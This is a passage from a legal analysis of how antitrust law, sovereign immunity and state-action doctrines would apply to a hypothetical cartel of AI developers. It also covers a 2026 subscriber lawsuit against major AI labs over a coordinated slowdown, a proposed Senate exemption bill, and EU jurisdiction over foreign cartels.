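On August 31, 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia allowed price-fixing claims against US shale producers to proceed. He rejected the political question and act of state defences because the central claim concerned an agreement among American companies, as PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026) explains. He also found that established antitrust law supplied the standards for deciding that claim, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Lose Bid to Toss Oil Price Antitrust Case* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about a conspiracy led by governments.

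The shale plaintiffs also presented more facts than the drivers in *D'Augusta* did. MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026) reports that Judge Garcia relied on the companies' reduced output together with their communications, their common ownership and the structure of the market. Mealey's *Plaintiffs Say Defendants' Citation To Supplemental Authority In Shale Case Fails* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had also told him that FTC investigations found collusive communications about restricting output.

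Berger Montague, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says on its page *In re Shale Oil Antitrust Litigation* that 49 of the complaint's 54 claims survived in whole or in part. The federal claim seeks only an injunction, and the damages claims rely on state law, which is suited to plaintiffs who bought fuel at the end of the supply chain. The companies deny wrongdoing, and some point out that they increased output during the alleged conspiracy. Garcia has not decided whether there was an agreement. His ruling does not bind other courts, but these plaintiffs have gotten further than the retailers in *Spectrum Stores* or the drivers in *D'Augusta*, who both lost on motions to dismiss.

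### Scalia on both sides

Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago, helped OPEC's members win the machinists' case. At trial he represented an Indonesian business group, one of the outside groups that argued for dismissal, and on appeal he represented the OPEC countries. He later wrote the Supreme Court's opinions in *Weltover* and *Kirkpatrick*.

At trial, he argued that the same act can sound commercial or governmental depending on how it is described, as with "hiring employees" and "hiring diplomats or soldiers." He proposed that judges choose the narrower description when the broader one would involve them in matters sensitive to foreign governments. Hauk did so when he described the OPEC countries' conduct as setting terms for the removal of oil.

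As a judge, Scalia removed much of the legal support for the result he had won as a lawyer. In *Weltover*, he chose the broad description and treated Argentina's bonds simply as bonds. In *Kirkpatrick*, he ruled out embarrassment to a foreign government as a reason for dismissal, although the Ninth Circuit had relied largely on the risk of insulting OPEC's members. This does not show that he was inconsistent, because a lawyer does not have to believe his client's argument.

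### Would the machinists win today?

William Dodge, a law professor who writes for the Transnational Litigation Blog, thinks both main grounds for dismissal would now fail. On immunity, he argues that Hauk narrowed the description of the activity by including its sovereign setting, which is "precisely what Weltover forbids". Private companies can limit production, so a state that does the same is acting commercially. On act of state, the union wanted a ruling that OPEC's members had broken American law, which did not require the court to find their production limits invalid at home.

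Dodge is right about Hauk's method, but his conclusion on immunity may be too broad. An oil ministry that orders every producer in the country to cut output, including private companies, uses the same kind of power as a government that restricts currency exchange, which was Scalia's example of a sovereign act. A government that tells its own oil company to pump less acts more like an owner. OPEC's members have done both, so a court would need to know how each one carried out its quota.

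The courts that still follow the 1981 decision have not directly answered Dodge's act of state argument. Neither *Spectrum Stores* nor *D'Augusta* mentions *Kirkpatrick*. The Fifth Circuit came closest to a reply when it reasoned that control over natural resources is inherently sovereign, and that any relief would override the governments' decisions in practice, whatever the court said about their validity. Ninth Circuit panels also have a procedural reason to follow the 1981 decision, because a three-judge panel must follow an earlier panel unless a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it. The judges in *D'Augusta* did not discuss whether *Kirkpatrick* meets that standard.

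The point about relief has some force when the plaintiff wants an injunction against a state, because a court that orders Kuwait to ignore its own production limit is treating that limit as if it had no effect. The point is much weaker when the plaintiff wants damages from a company, because the limit stays in place and the company pays for having joined an agreement that American law forbids. Dodge therefore has the stronger argument, at least for the kind of suit that the AI customers would bring.

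Even if he is right about everything, the machinists might still lose, because they would be indirect purchasers and would have to prove that OPEC had raised the price of their petrol.

### How far AI resembles oil

Computing power is manufactured, whereas oil is a natural resource that governments have long insisted belongs to the nation. A data centre needs land and electricity, which are closer to natural resources, but its chips usually come from abroad and the owner can move them. Unused computing time also can't be saved and sold later, as oil can. Computing quotas therefore can't be defended with the argument OPEC's supporters make for oil quotas, that without them members would use up their only valuable resource at very low prices.

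OPEC's member governments adopt production limits unanimously and carry them out through companies they own or participate in. In the invented cartel, the companies made the agreement and no government required it. This difference matters most because it separates the shale case from *Spectrum Stores*. It could disappear if A's chairman also turned out to be his country's technology minister. A would then argue that its chairman was speaking for the government when he agreed to the price floor, as could be argued of Ramírez.

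The customers would not necessarily win just because they are suing companies. Lukoil, which had private owners, and Motiva, which was half owned by Shell, both benefited from the ruling in *Spectrum Stores*. The court focused on whose decisions the plaintiffs were attacking, and the defendants' ownership made little difference. Because A and B are companies, however, they could not easily claim, as the OPEC countries did, that they are not "persons" under the Sherman Act.

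OPEC's members owned refineries and distribution businesses in the United States, so the plaintiffs could ask the court to order a sale, but Washington also risked losing foreign investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* page, summarizing the Chamber's brief in one of these suits, warns that litigation might encourage OPEC members to withdraw their American investments. That warning matters less if A runs its models at home and owns little in the United States, and more if A's government has invested heavily in American AI companies, as some Gulf states have.

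Executive policy may be the greatest difference between the OPEC suits and a suit against AI developers. In 2011 the government could point to 35 years of diplomacy with oil exporters, and it had never brought an antitrust case against any of them. The country needed their oil, including for its armed forces. The government has no comparable record with foreign AI developers, and American customers can buy from companies at home. However, the licensing regime would be a product of diplomacy, and if the United States belonged to it, the State Department might ask the court not to hear the case. The customers would answer that the regime decides who may build frontier AI and has never set a price for it.

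### Which OPEC defences carry over

The routine defences from the OPEC suits carry over best to a suit against AI developers. Customers who bought from a reseller would face the rule that ended the machinists' damages claim, and anyone who sued the licensing body could have the same trouble serving it that Prewitt and Freedom Watch had serving OPEC. The customers would also have to plead more facts than the drivers did in *D'Augusta*. They should say who attended the meeting, when and where it took place, and how each company's prices and capacity changed afterwards. They should also be ready to rule out innocent explanations for the cap, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

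The natural-resource argument applies poorly to AI. At most it would help A defend the capacity cap, as in the comparison with Mexican salt, but it does little to justify a price floor on American subscriptions. B and C, which probably have no immunity, could raise it only as an act of state defence.

The act of state and political question defences depend more than they should on where the customers sue. In Texas, A could cite *Spectrum Stores* as binding and argue that the cartel is an arrangement between governments. In New York, that decision would not bind the court, and A would have to overcome the Second Circuit's ruling on Haitian phone charges. D would have the weakest claim to either defence, because it is a private American company and the shale producers have already lost the same argument.

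The customers' greatest risk is that the facts turn out to be more like OPEC's than they thought. An internal email might show that the governments behind A, B and C agreed on the capacity cap before the companies met, and told the companies to carry it out. The defendants would then say that the cap was always an agreement between states. The customers could still pursue the price floor claim, but only if their complaint gave enough detail to support it without the cap. The retailers in *Spectrum Stores* had no such second claim, because they said so little about the refineries.

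## When the developer's own government is behind the agreement

Licensee D is a private American company, so the defences that the OPEC countries used are of little help to it. D may still argue that a domestic government approved the agreement, encouraged it or owns part of the company. The result depends mainly on which government was involved, because states can authorise some restraints on competition that federal officials cannot.

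### Raisins and wine

The state-action doctrine began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which a raisin producer challenged a California programme that supported prices by limiting how much of his crop he could sell. If the growers had agreed on those limits among themselves, they would probably have violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But a state commission had approved the plan after public hearings, and the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply, even though nearly all the raisins left California and people elsewhere paid most of the cost. *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) repeats *Parker*'s reasoning that the states are sovereign except where Congress has limited them, and that courts should not assume Congress took away a state's control over its own officers unless Congress said so.

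*Midcal* concerned a California law that made wine wholesalers charge whatever price the producer had chosen. A wholesaler that charged less could lose its licence. In July 1978 the state accused Midcal, a distributor in southern California, of selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the producer's price. Midcal admitted the accusation and challenged the law.

The Court drew two requirements from its earlier cases. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition in this way, and it must actively supervise how private parties carry the policy out. California's legislature had clearly meant to let producers control prices, but the state enforced any price a producer picked without setting prices, checking whether they were reasonable or watching the market. The Court refused to let a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" protect private price fixing. It added that a state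 would be immune if it took over the liquor trade completely, as Virginia had.

A government can also restrict competition without any agreement among sellers. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), landlords challenged a city's rent ceilings as price fixing. According to Justia's summary of the decision, a restraint that a government imposes by itself is not a conspiracy just because everyone has to obey it. If a state board set a minimum price for AI subscriptions on its own authority, developers would not need the state-action doctrine, because charging that price would not make them conspirators. They would need it if they had chosen the price themselves and the board had merely enforced it, as California did with wine.

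### The hospital and the dentists

A state can give a public body broad powers without intending it to suppress competition. Georgia let local hospital authorities buy and lease hospitals, and one authority used that power to buy the only rival of the hospital it already owned. The authority argued that the legislature must have foreseen such purchases. According to Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc* (2013), the argument failed because states routinely give private corporations the same powers to buy and lease property, so granting them to a hospital authority did not amount to a policy of replacing competition with a monopoly.

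Two years later the Court considered a regulator run by the people it regulated. North Carolina's dental board consisted of six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist, and one consumer appointed by the governor. According to the opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), which FindLaw reprints, dentists began to complain about beauticians and others who whitened teeth for less. Few of the complaints mentioned harm to patients. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses to stop, many warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, but the businesses stopped offering it.

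The FTC sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy held that when active market participants make up a controlling number of a board's decision-makers, the state must supervise the board as it would a private trade association. Calling the board a state agency made no difference. He set out what supervision requires:

- the supervisor must review the substance of the decision, not just the procedure;
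- the supervisor must have the power to veto or change it;
- the supervisor must actually decide, because the mere possibility of review is not enough;
- the supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

The board had none of this. It relied on threatening letters, although it could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed.

Justice Alito rightly pointed out in dissent that the raisin programme in *Parker* also existed to benefit the people it regulated and could not begin until at least ten growers had asked for it, so *Parker* might have come out differently under the new test. He also doubted that anyone could apply the test reliably. The majority did not explain what a "controlling number" is, or whether a dentist who stops practising during a term on the board is still a market participant. An industry can also influence its regulator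 in many ways without holding seats on it.

Alito is right that the test is crude, but it covers the most dangerous arrangement, in which regulators earn money from the market they regulate. The dentists earned money from teeth whitening, so they had a direct reason to raise prices. A regulator who is merely too friendly with an industry may have no such reason.

### A state AI board with developers on it

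Suppose a state legislature creates a nine-member board to license frontier AI developers, and five of the members work for such developers, including D. The statute requires the board to set "conditions for safe operation" and allows it to limit how much computing power each licensee uses. The board then adopts a price floor and a capacity cap.

The price floor should fail at the first step. A power to set safety conditions does not imply that developers should stop competing on price, much as a power to buy hospitals did not imply a policy of buying up rivals. The cap has a better chance, because a limit on computing power necessarily limits what the licensees can offer. But five members work for companies that would profit from a shortage, so someone independent would have to review the cap.

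Letting the cap take effect unless an official objected within thirty days would not be enough supervision to give the developers immunity. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), several states had used a similar system for title insurers' fees, and the insurers lost their immunity where officials had not really examined the rates. The supervisor would also need staff who could judge whether the cap had anything to do with safety, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers. Justice Alito worried about the same problem in dentistry, where he thought a board of accountants would be less self-interested but much worse at regulating the profession.

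Some of his other questions would be hard to answer in the case of AI. A board member on leave from a developer probably expects to go back, and a former employee may hold shares worth more than a lifetime of board salary. No court has settled whether either is an active market participant. A legislature could avoid most of these problems by making the developers advisers and letting only officials with no stake in the industry vote.

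### Why the doctrine stops at the fifty states

*Parker* is based on the constitutional relationship between the states and the federal government. Foreign governments are not part of that relationship, so a company acting under a foreign government's direction must rely on other rules, chiefly the foreign sovereign compulsion defence. Federal officials cannot use *Parker* to set aside a federal statute.

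Licensee C needs an order and a penalty for disobeying it, but an American company can rely on a state's permission alone. In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court protected trucking companies that had jointly proposed rates to state regulators, even though some of the states allowed this without requiring it. Permission from Switzerland did not protect the Swiss watchmakers. The difference makes some sense because the state regulators also reviewed the truckers' rates, whereas an American judge has no reliable way to check how closely a foreign ministry supervises its companies.

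None of this helps D with the invented cartel, because no state adopted the price floor or the cap.

### When the federal government owns the company

The federal government can usually avoid antitrust liability for its own conduct, but a company does not gain that protection just because the government owns shares in it. The leading case is *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004). Flamingo made mail sacks for the Postal Service until it lost its contract. It accused the Service of trying to create a monopoly in mail sacks by giving work to cheaper foreign manufacturers without letting American companies compete for it.

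Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, so an appeals court thought the antitrust claim could go ahead. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Permission to sue an institution does not determine which laws apply to it. The Sherman Act applies to "persons", and the Court had already held that the United States is not one. Congress had made the Postal Service an independent establishment within the executive branch. It also had public duties that a business would not have, such as delivering everywhere, and it could not set its own postage rates freely. In both form and function, it was part of the government. (Congress responded in 2006 by applying the antitrust laws to the Service's competitive products, though it did not let plaintiffs collect damages.)

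Unlike the Postal Service, D is a private company with a federal shareholder, and its managers set its prices. The federal government holds similar stakes in real companies, and these don't turn the companies into government departments. In August 2025 it agreed to take almost 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a seat on the board. In June 2025, when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government obtained a golden share that lets the President block certain decisions, such as closing plants.

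Even a much larger stake might not protect D. If the federal government bought 60% of D on the stock market, D would still be an ordinary corporation with a majority shareholder. The FSIA's majority-ownership test, which helps Licensee A, does not cover American companies. In a 1995 free-speech case, the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government permanently controlled its board. A federal AI laboratory that Congress set up in the same way could argue that it, too, is part of the government. But in *Flamingo* the Court considered function as well as form, and a laboratory that sold subscriptions for profit and set its own prices would have a weaker case than the Postal Service.

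A federal order helps D more than federal share ownership does. In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), a company wanted to add new domain endings to compete with .com. Network Solutions, which ran the central list of endings under an agreement with a federal agency, refused to add them because the agency had told it to refuse. The Second Circuit held that Network Solutions was immune for that refusal but declined to give government contractors general immunity. A federal order would therefore protect D only for the conduct the order covered.

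An agency cannot protect D just by putting a restriction into a contract. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company argued that the terms of its contracts with a federal bureau shielded it from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

### Encouragement from federal officials

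D is more likely to have received informal encouragement. Perhaps an official told its chief executive that a price war among AI developers would be bad for the country. The Supreme Court considered this kind of encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

There was too much oil in the early 1930s, and small refiners with nowhere to store their petrol sold it for whatever they could get. These sales pulled down the market price, which determined what many other buyers paid. The big oil companies began buying the surplus, each taking responsibility for one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners". This kept petrol off the market and the price rose, although the companies did not fix a particular price.

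The companies pointed out that federal officials had wanted higher oil prices too. Under a recovery statute of 1933, the government could approve industry agreements and exempt them from antitrust law, but the companies had not obtained that approval for their buying programme. The Supreme Court struck down central parts of the statute in 1935, while the programme was still running. The Court later upheld the companies' convictions. It held that it did not matter if officials had "winked at" the programme or "tacitly approved" it, because Congress had prescribed a way to obtain immunity and the companies had not used it.

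D's conversation with an official would therefore be no defence, though it might lead the Department of Justice not to sue. A company that relied on a clear official assurance could also argue that convicting it of a crime would be unfair. But the department cannot give up claims that belong to D's customers or to state attorneys general.

### Agreements that the government approves in advance

Congress has created a proper route for some agreements that serve national defence. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law that dates from the Korean War, lets the President or an official acting for him sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors. The procedure is demanding:

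1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or the country's preparedness for it.
2. The sponsoring official issues rules for developing the agreement, after consulting the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC.
3. The companies negotiate at meetings that a federal employee chairs, and someone keeps a full record.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
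5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.

A company that follows the agreement then has a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims. It must prove that it kept to the terms, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

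D could ask for such an agreement if, for example, the government wanted American developers to reserve computing capacity for the armed forces. The Attorney General might accept a temporary cap on commercial sales as part of that plan. A minimum price for ordinary subscribers would be much harder to justify. Later approval would not cover a deal the four licensees had already made in private.

### Regulation that displaces antitrust law

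Congress sometimes regulates an industry so closely that courts infer an antitrust exemption that no statute states. *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007) is the leading modern example. Investors sued ten investment banks over the sale of shares in several hundred technology companies. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to customers who promised to buy more later at rising prices, paid inflated commissions, or also bought less attractive shares.

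The Supreme Court held that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims because the two were clearly incompatible. It asked whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates, whether a regulator had authority over it, whether the regulator used that authority, and whether applying both laws would give companies conflicting instructions. The Court assumed that the regulator disapproved of what the banks had done and would continue to disapprove. It worried that juries would misjudge which cooperation was lawful, and that banks would then avoid useful discussions that the regulator allowed.

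D would want to rely on this precedent, because developers also have to talk to each other about subjects close to what antitrust law forbids. But no federal agency regulates the price of AI subscriptions. If the United States joined the licensing regime and Congress gave an agency power to limit computing capacity, D could argue that a jury should not second-guess the agency's limits. The argument would not cover a cap that the licensees had agreed on without the agency, and it would hardly apply to the price floor. Congress could also rule out the argument with a clause preserving antitrust law, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

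### Asking for a restriction

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects companies that ask an American government to limit competition, even if limiting competition is their only purpose. In *Noerr* (1961), railway companies paid for a publicity campaign against truckers, some of it through groups that appeared independent. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union lobbied for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics, and that a government needs to hear what people want.

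So D, A, B and C could jointly ask Congress to require a price floor, but they could not agree on one while they waited. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. did something similar in 1983, when they stopped representing poor defendants until the city paid them more, which it did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had fixed prices, because they had used the boycott to put pressure on the government. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers that agreed to withhold new models until Congress passed a law.

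Antitrust protection for lobbying also depends on the audience. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring filled a meeting of a private fire-safety association with their own people, who voted against approving plastic pipe. Many states adopted the association's code as law, but the association was not a government, and the steel makers were liable for the effect of the vote itself. If a private standards body ran part of the licensing regime, D could not assume that votes there count as lobbying.

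### The September 2026 lawsuit

These rules now matter to a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow AI development together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, according to Fortune. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

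The subscribers say that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription worth less. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes in its title the phrase that the subscribers treat as the companies' agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at leading laboratories urged the government to support an international slowdown of automated AI development. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the staff wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that development. The subscribers use that sentence to argue that each company would not have slowed down without a deal.

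The complaint avoids *Noerr-Pennington*. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and they support any company that slows down on its own.

The subscribers' hardest task may be proving an agreement. A chief executive who praises a rival's essay might be accepting a proposal or just expressing an opinion. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received the same letter proposing restrictions, knew that the others had received it, and then imposed the restrictions. The subscribers have something like that letter, but they also need to show what the companies did next, such as postponing a model that was ready.

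Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence." The subscribers can call that a promise to start coordinating at once, while OpenAI can say it meant its own safety work or cooperation that the law already permits.

Damages would be hard to prove, as they are for any delayed model. The companies would ask the court to apply the rule of reason, since a pause for safety is not an ordinary output limit. Even under that rule, *Professional Engineers* would limit them to arguments about competition. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these points yet.

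No government owns or directs these four defendants, so the court will probably say little about sovereign immunity. It could still be the first to rule on whether American AI developers can slow down together without permission from Congress.

### The requests for permission

Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and suggested that the government could mediate between the laboratories, or at least allow them to talk by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The legal form he had in mind is unclear. After *Socony-Vacuum*, an informal waiver from the executive would not protect the companies from lawsuits by their customers.

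The first official reaction came three days after the essay. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Ferguson gave this as his personal opinion, named no company, and said the President would set AI policy.

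President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune. The companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

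Opposition also came from people who want more regulation. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

### What S. 5105 would exempt

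Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already proposed an exemption in S. 5105, which they introduced on July 23, 2026, about seven weeks before Amodei's essay (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation (U.S. Senate, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*).

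The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance on serious AI security risks. The risks it lists include theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

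The bill would not require the government to approve the agreement. This makes it much easier to use than section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which nothing takes effect until the Attorney General makes a written finding. The bill would also keep the notices out of public records, so customers might learn about an agreement only after they had sued.

The main safeguard is that a company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and "exclusively" for security, meaning that other purposes made up no more than an insubstantial part of what it did. The Attorney General could still get an injunction if the company failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Private plaintiffs would keep any claim that the exemption did not cover.

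The bill states that it does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but as written, that sentence applies only to the information-sharing exemption, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The omission probably would not protect a price floor, since a floor does not delay or limit anything for security reasons. It could matter for a capacity cap, which D might describe as a limit on the "use" of AI. The customers would then have to rely on the purpose test, but their argument would be strong, because companies that agree on a cap and a minimum price at the same meeting will struggle to show that money was an insubstantial part of their reason.

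The bill also may not cover this cartel. It applies to agreements between "non-Federal entities", a term it borrows from a 2015 cybersecurity statute. That statute excludes foreign powers, under a definition that includes entities that a foreign government directs and controls. Licensee A would probably be excluded, and B might be. C's status is less certain because its government controls its output but perhaps not the rest of its business. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, D might be able to agree on a safety pause with another private American developer but not with A, even though a pause that left out the foreign laboratories might achieve little.

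### Exemption, guidance or neither

The case for an exemption is that companies may want to slow down but be afraid to do it alone, for the reason the July statement gave. An agreement would remove that fear but expose them to treble damages. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court directed industries with this kind of problem to Congress, which is also the only body that can stop private suits.

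Critics answer that safety is an old excuse for limiting competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous opinions from antitrust experts. One recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others feared that Congress would write a rule that technology soon made obsolete or that served short-term politics. At least one was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could become a slippery slope.

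Most of the group preferred guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department already issues business review letters, which tell a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts replied, so its survey is better evidence of the arguments than of what antitrust lawyers generally think.

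Other contributors wanted neither. One thought the answer was to regulate AI before companies release it, and another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A lawyer at Vinson & Elkins thinks the companies have more freedom than the debate implies. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

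Guidance seems adequate for sharing information about dangerous capabilities, which rarely harms customers, but it protects a joint slowdown only weakly. Private subscribers brought the September suit, and a letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped them. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that agencies may have no authority to weigh safety against competition, since the Supreme Court has told courts not to. If a joint slowdown needs protection at all, it therefore needs a statute, which should require an official to decide whether the restriction is necessary. S. 5105 relies on notice, so the first independent review might come in court, after the companies had been limiting their output for a year.

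### Licensee D's defence

D could try each of these arguments against the customers, but the facts of the example support none of them.

| D's argument | What D would need | What D has |
|---|---|---|
| State action | A clear state policy and active supervision | No state involvement |
| Federal ownership | To be part of the federal government | A 5% shareholder |
| Federal encouragement | An order, or an exemption from Congress | At most, an official's approval |
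| Section 708 | An approved voluntary agreement | A private deal |
| Implied immunity | A federal regulator with power over the conduct | A licensing regime that does not cover prices |
| *Noerr-Pennington* | A request to a government | A promise to competitors |

The capacity cap would be easier to defend than the price floor if the U.S. government had ordered D to keep its capacity below a certain level. D could then cite *Name.Space* and would not need to show that a foreign government had ordered anything. The order would not protect A, B and C unless it applied to them too, and it would not explain why D had promised its competitors to charge a minimum price.

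If A keeps its immunity for the cap and C proves compulsion, the customers can pursue D for the whole loss from the cap. Federal antitrust law gives D no right to make the others pay their share afterwards, as the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). On the original figures, D could owe the full $1.8 billion for each year of the cartel.

The federal government would bear about $90 million of that through its 5% stake. It may also be one of D's customers, in which case it could sue for treble damages itself. If the Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute D, it would be acting for a government with a financial interest on both sides of the case. The subscribers can sue without the department's permission, which is a good reason for Congress to think carefully before taking away their claims.

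## Bringing the case in Europe, Britain or China

The licensees' customers outside the United States overpay $400 million a year, and after *Empagran* few of them can recover it in an American court. They can instead sue or ask a regulator to act in Europe, Britain or China, where the law also forbids competitors to fix prices. None of these legal systems makes immunity depend, as the FSIA does, on whether a government directly holds most of a company's shares, so A's 60% state ownership matters much less.

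### State-owned companies as "undertakings"

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the EU's main rule against cartels, covers agreements between "undertakings". In *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (1991), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is funded. The Court found that Germany's public employment office was an undertaking when it found jobs for business executives.

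Economic activity usually means offering goods or services on a market, and it does not include exercising public power. In *SAT v Eurocontrol* (1994), an airline refused to pay charges to the international organisation that managed European airspace, accusing it of abusing its position. The Court held that competition law did not apply because controlling air traffic and collecting the charges for it were tasks for a public authority. The AI licensing body could make the same argument about granting licences. But an entity can be an undertaking for only some of its activities. A state laboratory that inspects models for a ministry and also sells subscriptions is an undertaking when it sells them.

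Article 106(1) TFEU bars EU governments from adopting or keeping measures for public companies that conflict with the competition rules. A 1993 order in *Ladbroke Racing v Commission* describes this provision, then numbered differently, as a ban on state legislation that could affect how those rules apply to such companies. Article 106(2) makes a limited exception for companies that a public authority has entrusted with a service of general economic interest, such as delivering post to remote villages, but only so far as the competition rules would obstruct that task. A would struggle to show that a public task required it to agree on prices with its rivals.

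The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has acted against state-owned companies inside and outside the EU. In 2017 it fined Lithuania's state railway €28 million for tearing up a stretch of track that a customer could have used to switch to a Latvian competitor. The courts later reduced the fine to about €20 million. Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled gas company, argued in 2012 that Russian law gave it public functions and strategic status. The Commission continued its case anyway, and in 2018 it made Gazprom accept binding commitments on how it sold gas in central and eastern Europe.

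### Agreements made outside the EU

European law has two tests for whether it reaches conduct abroad, which Linklaters (2017) traces to a cartel case and a merger case. In the cartel case, *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers in countries including Finland, Canada and the United States had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice looked at where companies implemented an agreement rather than where they formed it, because they could otherwise escape the law by meeting somewhere else. Selling to European customers at the coordinated price counted as implementation in Europe, even for a producer with no European office.

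Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that US law exempted from the Sherman Act. They argued that Europe should respect that policy. The Court saw no conflict, because the United States allowed such associations but did not require them. (In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings in the case, since the producers' similar prices did not prove that they had colluded.)

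The merger case was *Gencor* (1999), about two companies that mined platinum in South Africa. The EU's General Court, which hears most challenges to Commission decisions, upheld the Commission's power to block their merger because it would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. Lawyers call this standard the qualified effects test, and it resembles the American effects doctrine. The Court of Justice did not endorse it until *Intel* in 2017 (Competition Bulletin 2017).

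Intel had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to postpone or cancel laptops that used a rival's chips. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court*, Intel objected that neither company was European, that they had made the agreements in China, and that it sold the chips outside the EU. The EU's Court of Justice accepted jurisdiction anyway, because the agreements were part of a wider strategy to keep computers with the rival's chips off the market, including in Europe. It sent the case back on other grounds. The ruling on jurisdiction is useful to customers who complain that the cartel delayed a new AI model, because the harm in Intel's case also came from products being delayed or cancelled.

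The Court went further in February 2026, in thirteen judgments on a cartel of airlines. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Airfreight cartel* (2026) recounts that the airlines had coordinated fuel and security surcharges on cargo from December 1999 to February 2006, and that the Commission fined them €776 million in 2017. The airlines argued that the Commission could not punish them for cargo flown into Europe from other continents, because they had made almost all of those sales outside Europe. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* (2026) explains that the Court rejected this argument and confirmed that either test is sufficient by itself. The Court also held that the Commission need only show probable effects, not actual ones.

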